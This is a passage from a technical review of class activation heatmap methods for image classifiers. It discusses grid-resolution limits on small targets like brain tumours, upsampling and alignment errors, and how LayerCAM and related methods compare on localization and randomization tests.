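Geometry sets a firm limit on localizing targets smaller than a cell. If a target lands at a random position on the grid, the average number of cell centres inside it equals $n$, its area measured in cells, whatever its shape. The chance that it contains at least one centre is therefore at most $n$. A square half a cell wide has $n = 0.25$ and contains a centre a quarter of the time, so even if the brightest cell were always the best choice, its centre would miss the target in three images out of four.

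The figure of four therefore rests mainly on measurement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared maps from the final layer with maps that also used a finer layer, on groups of progressively smaller PASCAL VOC objects. The finer layer began to improve the energy share and IoU when the average object in the group had between 4.5 and 3.3 cells on the 7 × 7 grid. This matches the predicted threshold, but the geometric argument predicts it for the pointing game, and the finer layer improved pointing game results in every group.

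The brain scans also point to a lower threshold. The finer layer slightly reduced the energy share over all the tumours, which average 2.1 cells, but increased it for tumours below 5% of the image, which average 1.2 cells. Four cells is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the point where a finer layer starts to help seems to depend on the network and the images.

### Brain tumours smaller than a cell

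The brain scans come from *BRISC* (Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 6,000 contrast-enhanced MRI slices selected from public collections. A trained team outlined the tumours, and a radiologist and a physician checked the work. Each slice shows a glioma, a meningioma, a pituitary tumour or no tumour, viewed from one of three directions. The original collections did not identify patients, so several slices may come from the same person. The test slices are therefore not fully independent, and significance tests that treat them as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

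Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B1, a compact convolutional network, to tell the four classes apart, and it reached 97.9% accuracy on the test slices. Its input is 240 × 240 pixels and its final grid is 8 × 8, so each cell is 30 pixels wide. They computed heatmaps for 859 test slices with tumours. The table shows results for the final layer only. Their own method, SVD-Fusion, weights each position using the few strongest patterns in the gradient.

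| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 254 | 305 | 300 |
| Average share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Average cells on the 8 × 8 grid | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 9.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| Pointing game, HiResCAM | 12.2% | 55.7% | 5.7% |
| Pointing game, LayerCAM | 20.1% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Pointing game, SVD-Fusion | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
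| Median lift, Grad-CAM | 1.30 | 3.01 | 0.84 |
| Median lift, SVD-Fusion | 1.71 | 4.16 | 1.63 |

The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the pituitary tumour in only 1.3% of slices. A point placed at random would do about as well, since these tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of cells in the feature grid, and say that the final layer cannot localize a target this small, however the method weights the channels.

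The cell count can explain only part of the poor localization. With an average of 0.90 cells, the geometric limit for randomly placed tumours could be as high as 90%, and LayerCAM scored 12.3% on the same grid. The low lift is even harder to attribute to the grid. A map that spread all its value evenly over the four cells around a tumour would have a lift of 64/4 = 16, but Grad-CAM put most of its value elsewhere in the image, and its median lift was 0.84, worse than a uniform map's.

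The tumours may also line up badly with the grid. The pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, and the middle of an eight-column grid is the border between two columns. In slices that show the head from the front or from above, a narrow tumour could therefore fall between cell centres more often than a randomly placed one. This would lower the pointing-game limit but would not explain the low lift. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did not test how tumour position affected the scores.

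Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of grid cells, 2.47 and 2.98, but every method in the table scores far better on meningiomas. The median lift of SVD-Fusion is 1.71 on gliomas and 4.16 on meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for each. Meningiomas have sharp edges and a fairly uniform appearance, so the evidence is probably inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, and the classifier may use these signs even though they lie outside the outline.

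If so, a correct heatmap would score badly on gliomas. They did not test this, for instance by hiding the swelling and checking whether the class score fell, so poor heatmaps remain a possible explanation. Either way, the cell count sets an upper limit on a map's precision, which the map may not reach.

### Thin objects

Cell counts can also be misleading when the target is thin. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects. In one photograph they show, the method missed the bicycles. They suggest that a 14 × 14 map is too coarse to capture such thin shapes.

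For thin targets, the narrowest width divided by the cell width is a better guide to how well the grid can localize them than the area. On a 14 × 14 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell is 16 pixels wide. A bicycle tube 4 pixels wide and 160 pixels long has the area of 2.5 cells but is only a quarter of a cell wide. If it runs along a row of the grid, it crosses at least ten cells and fills no more than a quarter of each. The background fills the rest, so no cell represents the tube alone. Measuring the bicycle by its bounding box would hide this problem, because the box also includes the gaps in the frame and wheels.

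The bicycle photograph is a single example, and the coarse map may not be the only cause of the failure. In another failure from the same set, the method highlighted two people's faces but not their clothes, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to faces being more useful for classification. The network may likewise have relied on only part of the bicycle. Yu and colleagues suggest that shrinking the grid can remove the signal of a thin object, such as a tripod, from the network. A sharper heatmap at the last layer could not recover that signal.

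### Estimating the limit before making a heatmap

A user can work out these limits from the grid size and the target's approximate size. The target's share of the image should be measured on the resized or cropped input, preferably from an outline rather than a box. The table shows the share a target needs to reach the area of one or four grid cells.

| Grid | One cell | Four cells |
|---|---|---|
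| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 14 × 14 | 0.51% | 2.0% |
| 28 × 28 | 0.13% | 0.51% |
| 56 × 56 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

If the target covers less than one grid cell, the heatmap's highest point may miss it even when the method picks the best cell. If it covers one to four cells, a compact target can contain the highest point, but the map will show little of its shape. If it covers more than four cells and is at least two cells wide at its narrowest, the grid is less likely to be the main problem. When the target covers too few cells, the user can try the deepest layer that has a finer grid, which loses some class meaning, or crop the image more tightly. Cropping changes what the network sees, so the user should check that the class score remains similar.

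It is safer to calculate how many grid cells the smallest targets that matter cover than to rely on the average. The PASCAL VOC objects covered 44.4% of the image on average, or almost 22 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, but in 103 of the 1,401 photographs they covered less than 5%, or under 2.5 cells.

If the target's size is unknown, outlining it in a few dozen images gives a usable range. The heatmap is a poor measure of size, because even a tiny piece of evidence produces a blob at least as wide as a cell. If the user doesn't know what the target is, as when checking whether a network relies on a hidden shortcut, the table gives the smallest cue that each grid could place reliably. A white square 5 pixels wide, like the one Birchfield added to his automobile images, would cover 0.05% of a 224-pixel photograph. That is 0.02 cells on a 7 × 7 grid and 0.4 on a 28 × 28 grid, and it reaches a full cell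 only at 56 × 56. On a coarser map, the user could see from the blob roughly where to look for such a mark, but not what it was.

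## Upsampling the map to image size and the errors it adds

A 7 × 7 heatmap has 49 values, while the photograph it covers has 50,176 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) calculate in *CAMERAS* that interpolation generates 99.9% of the values in the enlarged map. The network produces only the original 49, so the smooth outline around a dog's head, for example, comes mostly from the interpolation formula.

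### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement

Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives each pixel the value of the closest cell, so every cell becomes a flat 32 × 32 block. Bilinear enlargement blends the four closest cells. If the cells have values $a$ and $b$ in the upper row and $c$ and $d$ in the lower row, a pixel that lies a fraction $s$ of the way across and $t$ of the way down gets

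$$(1-s)(1-t)\,a + s(1-t)\,b + (1-s)\,t\,c + s\,t\,d$$

For example, a pixel a quarter of the way from a cell with value 4 to a neighbour with value 0 in the same row gets the value 3. The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result lies between the smallest and largest of the four cell values.

Bicubic enlargement fits cubic curves through a 4 × 4 block of cells, which makes it the smoothest and slowest of the three according to *Hitchhiker's Guide to Super-Resolution* (2022). Some of its sixteen weights are negative, so the result can leave the range of the cells. If two neighbouring cells are 1 and the rest are 0, bilinear enlargement gives 1 halfway between the two, while a common version of the bicubic kernel (with its constant set to −0.75) gives 1.19. The bicubic map therefore peaks on the border between the cells, at a value the network never produced. It also dips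 to about −0.11 in the nearby background. If the software then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the dip becomes 0 and the rest of the empty background rises to about 9% of the maximum.

The documentation for PyTorch's resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, mentions this overshoot and suggests clipping the result. For a heatmap, the sensible limits are the smallest and largest values in the coarse map.

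All three methods compute each pixel as a weighted sum of the cells, with fixed weights that depend only on the pixel's position. They use neither the photograph nor the network, so they cannot show where inside a cell the evidence lies. The survey *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) makes the same point about ordinary images, saying that interpolation enlarges them "without bringing any more information".

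### How large does one active cell look?

Take a 7 × 7 map in which one cell, away from the border, is 1 and the rest are 0. The cell covers 1,024 pixels. Bilinear enlargement turns it into a peak that slopes down to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, so it colours an area 64 pixels wide. The area where the map exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, measured in cells, is

$$4\,(1 - t + t\ln t)$$

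Thresholding at half the maximum gives a region of 0.61 cells, or about 630 pixels. At 15% of the maximum, the threshold Selvaraju and colleagues used for drawing boxes, the region covers 2.26 cells, or about 2,300 pixels. Boxes around the two regions are 32 and 54 pixels wide. Lowering the threshold therefore almost quadruples the apparent area of the evidence, while the network's output stays the same.

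This also affects the IoU. If the object exactly filled the active cell, the map would score 0.61 with the threshold at half the maximum and 0.44 with the threshold at 15%. A nearest-neighbour map would score 1 at either threshold. That doesn't make nearest-neighbour enlargement more accurate in general, because real objects are rarely shaped like a cell.

With larger objects, changing the threshold mostly moves the edge of the highlighted region. Where a block of cells at 1 meets a block at 0, the half-maximum line runs along their border, and the 15% line runs about 11 pixels further out. This shift matters little for a dog 150 pixels wide, but it can nearly double the apparent width of a small tumour.

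The bilinear kernel also adds patterns to the heatmap. The slope changes abruptly along the rows and columns through the cell centres, and the contour around a single cell is a rounded diamond. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) noticed crosses and rhombuses in VGG-16 heatmaps and traced them to this kernel.

Their replacement spreads each cell over the photograph as a two-dimensional bell curve. They measured which pixels influence the last feature map of VGG-16 and fitted a bell curve to the result, with standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels. They reason that a cell's value depends on pixels well beyond its own 16-pixel square, so the enlarged map should cover those pixels too. On this 14 × 14 grid, the bell curve from one active cell exceeds half its maximum over about 4,600 pixels, compared with about 160 for bilinear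 enlargement. At the 15% threshold, the bell curve covers a quarter of the photograph.

Kim and colleagues combined this kernel with position-by-position gradient weights and multiplied each photograph by its heatmap. Class probability fell by 21.9% on average, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM. Much of that gain may come from the wider maps, which hide less of the photograph. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that a completely uniform map gets the best possible score on this metric. When Kim and colleagues kept the top half of the pixels in every map, the average drops were closer, at 39.9% for their method and 47.9% for Grad-CAM. The weights changed along with the kernel, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the enlargement. A single bell curve also assumes that every cell depends on the pixels around its own position, which is doubtful in deep networks, where the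 evidence can lie elsewhere.

### Measured effects of the kernel

Few studies appear to have measured how much the choice of kernel affects these heatmaps. The most detailed recent figures come from *Winsor-CAM*, which compares the three kernels on six networks retrained on PASCAL VOC photographs containing a single class. The table gives the Grad-CAM results at the last layer for correctly classified test images. To compute IoU, an automatic threshold converted each map into a region. Higher values are better for both metrics.

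| Network | IoU, nearest | IoU, bilinear | IoU, bicubic | Insertion, nearest | Insertion, bilinear | Insertion, bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.347 | 0.354 | 0.353 | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.379 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.369 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| VGG-16 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.885 |
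| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.387 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.810 | 0.799 | 0.794 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.299 | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.655 |

Bilinear enlargement gives a higher IoU than nearest-neighbour in every network, but only by 0.005 to 0.015. Bicubic and bilinear maps are nearly equal. The blocky nearest-neighbour maps score better on insertion in four of the six networks, so a smoother map is not reliably more faithful to the model.

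These differences are small, but so are many of the differences between heatmap methods. On ResNet-50's insertion score, the paper's own multi-layer method beats Grad-CAM with bilinear enlargement (0.782 to 0.760) but loses to it with nearest-neighbour enlargement (0.766 to 0.789). A comparison in which each method uses its own library's default kernel could therefore rank the methods wrongly.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) replaced bilinear enlargement with what it calls linear enlargement and found that one measured effect halved. All the tested methods then looked less discriminative than a plain gradient, but the main difference under study remained significant at all but one layer.

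Learned upsamplers are now common for enlarging photographs, and edge-aware ones fit a coarse map to the outlines in the image. Either could produce a crisp silhouette of the dog, but the learned upsampler would draw the added detail from its training images, and the edge-aware one from the photograph itself. Jalwana and colleagues argue that using such information from outside the model leads to failures on the weight randomization test. This is plausible because an outline copied from the photograph would remain however the weights changed. Few measurements of either kind of upsampler on class activation heatmaps seem to exist, so the size of the problem is unclear.

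### Alignment errors

Upsampling also requires a rule for where each cell centre falls on the photograph. The usual convention, *half-pixel alignment*, lines up the outer edges of the coarse map with those of the photograph. *Corner alignment* puts the centres of the outermost cells on the centres of the outermost pixels. In *Bilinear down/upsampling, aligning pixel grids, and that infamous GPU half pixel offset*, Wronski (2021) compares the two by doubling a row of two values, 0 and 1. Half-pixel alignment gives 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, while corner alignment gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

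The table shows where the centres of the seven cells in one row of the map fall on a photograph 224 pixels wide, counting the first pixel as 0. The last column follows the default of an old TensorFlow function, which uses neither convention.

| Cell | Half-pixel alignment | Corner alignment | Old TensorFlow default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 37.2 | 32 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 64 |
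| 4 | 111.5 | 111.5 | 96 |
| 5 | 143.5 | 148.7 | 128 |
| 6 | 175.5 | 185.8 | 160 |
| 7 | 207.5 | 223 | 192 |

Corner alignment stretches the map outwards by about 16%. The middle cell stays in place and the outermost cells move by 15.5 pixels, almost half a cell. The pituitary tumours in the previous section had the area of a square 27 pixels wide. If such a square were centred on an outer cell, the shift would move the peak outside it and turn a hit in the pointing game into a miss. The maximum shift is 7.5 pixels on a 14 × 14 grid and 1.5 pixels on a 56 × 56 grid. Maps from different layers therefore shift by different amounts, which matters for methods such as Poly-CAM that combine an enlarged deep map with a finer one.

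Most current defaults avoid this error:

- The PyTorch function uses nearest-neighbour enlargement unless the user picks another mode. For bilinear and bicubic modes it uses half-pixel alignment, and setting `align_corners=True` switches to corner alignment.
- The `resize` function in OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* defaults to bilinear, with half-pixel alignment. Its `INTER_AREA` option, which suits shrinking, gives blocks much like nearest-neighbour when used for enlarging.
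- TensorFlow's *tf.keras.ops.image.resize* also defaults to bilinear, again with half-pixel alignment.
- The deprecated TensorFlow's *tf.compat.v1.image.resize_bilinear* turns both conventions off by default, which moves the whole map up and to the left, as torchsample's *About Align Corners* explains. On a 7 × 7 map the shift is 15.5 pixels in each direction. A commenter in GitHub's *Bilinear interpolation behavior inconsistent with TF, CoreML and Caffe* reports that setting `half_pixel_centers=True` makes the function match PyTorch's default.

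Users can check which alignment their code uses by enlarging a map with one active corner cell and finding the brightest pixels. Half-pixel alignment produces a flat patch 16 pixels wide, because the corner cell's value also fills the strip between the cell's centre and the edge of the image, while corner alignment produces a single brightest pixel.

### Shifts from padding and cropping

Half-pixel alignment assumes that a cell's receptive field is centred over the cell's own square. This is true in VGG-16, whose 2 × 2 pooling windows centre each output between two inputs in each direction. The standard PyTorch ResNets shrink the grid with 7 × 7 and 3 × 3 windows, padded equally on both sides. For a window of width $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$, output $i$ is centred on input position

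$$s\,i - p + \frac{k-1}{2}$$

With $k=3$, $s=2$ and $p=1$, this is $2i$, and the 7 × 7 convolution with padding 3 gives the same result. After five such steps, the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64, ..., 192. A correctly aligned ResNet heatmap therefore places each value 15.5 pixels below and to the right of its receptive field's centre. This shift is small compared with ResNet-50's 483-pixel field but as large as the worst error from corner alignment, and none of the current defaults corrects it.

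Cropping can cause larger errors. A common preparation step shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224. In a 640 × 480 photograph, this crop covers only the central 420 × 420 pixels. If the software stretches the heatmap over the whole photograph, evidence at the left edge of the crop appears at the left edge of the photograph, 110 pixels from where it belongs. Padding a photograph to a square causes the opposite error, because stretching the map over the unpadded photograph moves evidence towards the middle. The safest approach is to draw the heatmap on the exact image that the network received, then reverse the preparation steps for both together.

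### Rescaling a nearly empty map

Before colouring the map, most software rescales it. *Winsor-CAM* gives a typical formula, used there for locating a map's centre of mass:

$$I(i,j) = \frac{M(i,j) - \min M}{\max M - \min M + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the map is constant, but it doesn't mark a map as weak. If the "cat" map peaks at 8 and the "dog" map at 0.02, both peak at almost exactly 1 after rescaling and get the same bright red. A picture without a dog can therefore produce a convincing "dog" heatmap from tiny values. The user can avoid this by printing the peak value before rescaling, or by colouring both maps on the same scale. The comparison only makes sense for the same network and target layer, since the size of the values varies between layers.

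Subtracting the minimum also exaggerates contrast if the map has no zeros. Suppose an object fills a quarter of the image, and the map is 6 on the object and 5 everywhere else. The energy share is 0.29 and the lift is 1.14, barely better than a uniform map. After rescaling, the object is 1 and everything else is 0, so the energy share is 1 and the lift is 4. Grad-CAM's final ReLU usually leaves some cells at zero, and then the subtraction changes nothing.

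### Getting a finer grid from the deep layer

A more detailed heatmap requires more cells from the network, and the simplest way to get them is to enlarge the input. A ResNet averages its last grid whatever the size, so it can take a 448-pixel input without changes and produce 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. The convolutions then take about four times as much computation. VGG-16 needs an adjustment because its first fully connected layer is built for a 7 × 7 grid.

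The larger input also adds real detail if the original photograph has more than 224 pixels per side. Otherwise it is just a blurred enlargement. Either way, objects cover more pixels than they did during training. An object 149 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the average size in the PASCAL VOC photographs of the previous section, is 665 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel input. Filters that learned to respond to a whole dog's head may then respond to only an ear, and each cell draws on less of the surrounding scene. The finer map explains the network's response to this enlarged image, which may differ from its response to the original.

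CAMERAS tries to limit this risk by combining several sizes. Jalwana and colleagues enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels, and run the network at each size. If the predicted class has changed, they skip that size. Otherwise they take the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer and enlarge both to the original image size with bilinear interpolation. They average each over the accepted sizes, giving $\bar{A}_k$ for the activations and $\bar{W}_k$ for the gradients of channel $k$, and combine them position by position:

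$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \bar{W}_k \odot \bar{A}_k\right)$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. At the output of a ResNet's last stage, the gradient of the class score is constant within each channel, so the formula amounts to averaging ordinary class activation maps over the image sizes. Any improvement there comes from the larger inputs and the averaging rather than from the position-by-position weights.

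The table shows the percentage of hits in the pointing game on all test images and on a harder subset.

| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM, all | CAMERAS, all | Grad-CAM, hard | CAMERAS, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007, ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 94.2 | 82.3 | 88.8 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, VGG-16 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| COCO 2014, ResNet-50 | 57.3 | 69.9 | 52.3 | 66.4 |
| COCO 2014, VGG-16 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 49.0 | 50.7 |

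ResNet-50 gains up to 14 points and VGG-16 almost nothing. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. ResNet-50 also starts from a coarser grid, so it may have had more to gain. The pointing game checks only one pixel per map, so these gains don't show that the finer outlines are correct.

Jalwana and colleagues also argue that averaging maps from larger inputs can't make the result less accurate than using the original size alone, because interpolation errors shrink as the grid becomes finer. They treat every coarse map as a sample of the same true map, but the network computes a different map at each size because the objects change size relative to its filters. The check on the predicted class catches only the worst cases, since the top class can stay the same while the evidence for it changes.

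The method also takes a lot of computation and memory. If the seven sizes are evenly spaced between 224 and 1,000 pixels, the convolutions take about 60 times as much computation as a single run at 224. Storing the enlarged activations and gradients for the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last stage takes about 0.8 gigabytes per image at standard precision. Jalwana and colleagues found that results stopped improving at around 1,000 pixels and changed little between five and ten steps, so a user can save some time by taking fewer steps.

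Removing strides, as in the dilated ResNets of the previous section, gives a finer grid without changing the size of the objects. It also takes more computation, because the network's third stage computes four times as many cells as before and the last stage sixteen times as many.

A user can also convert a ResNet trained with strides, although the gains Yu and colleagues reported may not carry over. If the user removes a stride and spreads out the later filters to match, every second cell in each direction keeps its old value. The cells in between hold roughly what the original network would have computed for a slightly shifted image. The final average includes these new cells, so the class score can change, and it is worth comparing with the original score. The map has four times as many cells but less than four times as much detail, because neighbouring cells have heavily overlapping receptive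 fields.

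## LayerCAM: weighting each position by its own gradient

Enlarging the input gives a finer grid but takes more computation. Earlier layers already have a finer grid, but Grad-CAM makes poor use of it because it averages the gradients across each channel. In *LayerCAM* (IEEE Transactions on Image Processing, 2021), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues instead weighted each position of each channel by its own gradient, provided the gradient was positive. They wanted usable maps from every layer for *weakly supervised* tasks, in which a system must locate or outline objects after training only on image labels such as "cat".

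### The formula and its two ReLUs

The value of the LayerCAM map at position $(i,j)$ is

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

At each position, LayerCAM takes each channel's gradient, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by the channel's activation there. It then sums the results over all channels. As in Grad-CAM, a single backward pass produces the gradients. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured an average of 916 milliseconds per image for both methods.

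The inner ReLU discards negative gradients, which mark positions where a stronger activation would lower the class score.

The outer ReLU usually has no effect. Activations from a ReLU layer are never negative, so the sum cannot be negative either. It does matter in networks such as EfficientNet, whose activation function can output some negative values, and when the code reads a tensor before the activation function is applied.

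Here is an example with one channel on a 2 × 2 grid:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | +4 | 8 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of zero and produces a blank map. LayerCAM gives the top left cell a value of 8, which estimates how far the class score would fall if the activation there dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same.

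HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations without the inner ReLU, gives the same final map here because its outer ReLU removes the −4. The two methods differ when channels make contributions of opposite sign at the same position. Suppose a second channel has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −3 in the top left cell. It contributes −9, so HiResCAM's total is −1, which the outer ReLU sets to 0. LayerCAM sets the second channel's negative gradient to 0 and still gives 8, even though the cell now counts slightly against the class.

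### Rescaling the maps before merging them

Jiang and colleagues merge maps from several layers into one. The maps may need rescaling first, because a shallow map can have a few very bright cells and a faint body. The code of torchcam, a heatmap library by François-Guillaume Fernandez, includes this step and credits it to the ninth equation of the LayerCAM paper:

$$M' = \tanh(\gamma M), \qquad \gamma = 2$$

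The function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so it brightens faint areas much more than bright ones. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.5 becomes 0.76 and 1 becomes 0.96. The map should be scaled to run from 0 to 1 beforehand, because raw values of 4 and 8 would both become almost exactly 1.

The rescaling keeps the pixels in the same order, so it cannot change a single map's score in the pointing game. It does change which pixels are above a given threshold. Cutting the rescaled map at half its maximum keeps the same pixels as cutting the original at 26% of its maximum, so comparing the IoU of rescaled and ordinary maps partly compares two thresholds. In a merged map, rescaling also changes how much each layer contributes.

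### Localization on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues applied LayerCAM to object localization, segmentation and defect localization. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) reprints the published localization scores for ImageNet's validation images. Top-1 scoring counts an image as correct if the network's first prediction is the right class and the box drawn from the heatmap has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Top-5 scoring uses the same rule but accepts the right class among the first five predictions.

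Cai and Abhayaratne also ran the methods themselves on VGG-16 and averaged the scores over every threshold from 0 to 1. The table gives both sets of results, in percent.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, published | 43.6 | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| Top-5, published | 54.0 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| Top-1, average over thresholds | 26.6 | 28.9 | 27.3 |
| Top-5, average over thresholds | 33.3 | 36.1 | 34.5 |

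LayerCAM's published lead over Grad-CAM is 3.6 points in the top-1 version. When results are averaged over thresholds, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points, and Grad-CAM++ scores higher than both. The average includes thresholds that nobody would choose, so it is a poor measure of the best possible box. But it shows that LayerCAM needs a well-chosen threshold, which a user without annotated images cannot easily find.

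### Segmentation seeds

A *segmentation seed* is a rough mask made from a heatmap and used in place of a hand-drawn outline to train a segmentation network. Cai and Abhayaratne made seeds with a ResNet-38 classifier and compared them with the true outlines. The table gives the mean IoU in percent. The first three rows use the best threshold for each method, as is usual in this field. "CAM" is the original class activation mapping.

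| | CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, training images | 46.5 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 54.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation images | 45.3 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 52.3 |
| COCO, validation images | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 31.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, training images, average over thresholds | 26.8 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 26.6 |

LayerCAM gains much more here than in localization, probably because a seed, unlike a box, has to follow the object's outline. The effect varies widely between classes. For sheep, IoU rose from 55.3% with CAM to 75.2% with LayerCAM, but for potted plants it fell from 37.9% to 34.9%.

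The advantage again disappears when results are averaged over thresholds. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that different layers are active at different points, so after merging, only a few points keep high values and most of the object stays faint. A high threshold then removes most of it.

They also tested the positive gradients alone, summed over channels and stages without multiplying by the activations. This scored 54.1% on the PASCAL VOC training images, against LayerCAM's 54.0%. In ResNet-38, then, the seeds seem to get nearly all their location information from the positive gradients and very little from the activations. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the gradients alone scored 43.1% in the top-1 version, below LayerCAM's published 47.2%.

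The paper's own method, Region-CAM, starts from these gradients. It groups positions with similar features and gives each position its group's average, which fills in the faint parts of the object. It scored 60.1% on the PASCAL VOC training images and 51.7% on ImageNet, so LayerCAM no longer has the best results on either task.

### Gaps left by max pooling

LayerCAM is well suited to locating defects because many are too small for a 7 × 7 grid, and it beat Grad-CAM on Dong and colleagues' photographs of industrial surfaces. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous gradient fusion class activation mapping*, used it with VGG-16 to outline laser damage on the optics of a high-power laser facility. The damage appears as bright spots on a dark background. They found that LayerCAM often broke a single damage site into several pieces, and that maps from shallow layers highlighted only the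 edges of large sites.

They trace the breaks to max pooling, which passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window. Suppose a 2 × 2 window contains activations of 5, 4, 4 and 3, and receives a gradient of 4. LayerCAM gives 20 at the largest value and 0 at the other three, although the channel was active at all four positions. Grad-CAM hides these gaps because it averages each channel's gradients over all positions.

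The result has a little more detail than a low-resolution map padded with zeros, which is how Han and colleagues describe it, because it also records where the largest value sits within each window, and different channels can peak at different positions. The gaps should also be smaller at a convolution further from the pooling step, because each 3 × 3 convolution in between spreads the gradient over neighbouring positions. Cai and Abhayaratne also saw noisier gradient maps in VGG-16 than in ResNet-38 and suspect max pooling, though they used different photographs for the two networks.

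To close the gaps, Han and colleagues share each gradient equally within its pooling window. In the example, every position gets a gradient of 1, so the map's values are 5, 4, 4 and 3. This gives a more complete outline, but the map no longer describes how the network responds, because a small change to any of the three smaller values would leave the window's maximum at 5 and the class score unchanged.

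The dark centres of large sites, by contrast, appear because shallow channels respond mainly to local edges and corners, and only weakly inside a large, even patch. Han and colleagues fill the centres by adding the brightness of the original photograph to the map. This works because damage is bright in these images, but the added detail comes from the photograph rather than the classifier.

### What happens when negative evidence is gone

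LayerCAM removes negative gradients, so channels that count against the class no longer cancel those that count for it. This can highlight more of an object, but it can also brighten things like the striped deck chair in the earlier "tiger cat" example, which only a channel with a negative weight could keep dark.

Huaiguang Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, makes a related objection using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total fairly among players by giving each the average amount it adds when it joins the others. If the players are grid positions and the output changes linearly with the activations, each position's share is the sum of gradient times activation over all channels, which is HiResCAM's map before the final ReLU. LayerCAM counts only the channels with positive gradients, so its values are not fair shares of the output.

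Cai concludes that methods such as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ often locate an object instead of explaining the network's decision. One of Cai's test images contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The network's least likely class for this image is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, and a good heatmap for that class should not focus on either animal. This is hard for LayerCAM because a cell stays dark only if every channel active there has a zero or negative gradient, which is unlikely with hundreds of channels.

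Suppose the target layer feeds global average pooling and then a single classifying layer, the *head*, whose weights $w_k$ are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Grad-CAM adds up $w_k A^k$, so positive and negative terms cancel on average, and each new set of weights gives a different pattern. LayerCAM adds up only the terms with positive weights, so its average map is proportional to $\sum_k A^k$, the layer's total activity, whatever the class. With 1,000 equally active channels and normally distributed weights, each cell would vary by only about 5% from one random head to the next. Real channels are not equally active, so the variation should be larger.

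### The randomization test on brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the cascading weight randomization test on 60 of the BRISC brain scans, with five random draws. The table gives the average rank correlation, ignoring its sign, between each method's maps before and after randomization. A high value means the map barely changed. The columns show how far down from the head the randomization reached, but the maps always come from the same layers.

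| Method | Head only | Down to block 6 | Down to block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCG-CAM | 0.244 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| SVD-Fusion, two layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| SVD-Fusion, deepest layer | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
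| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

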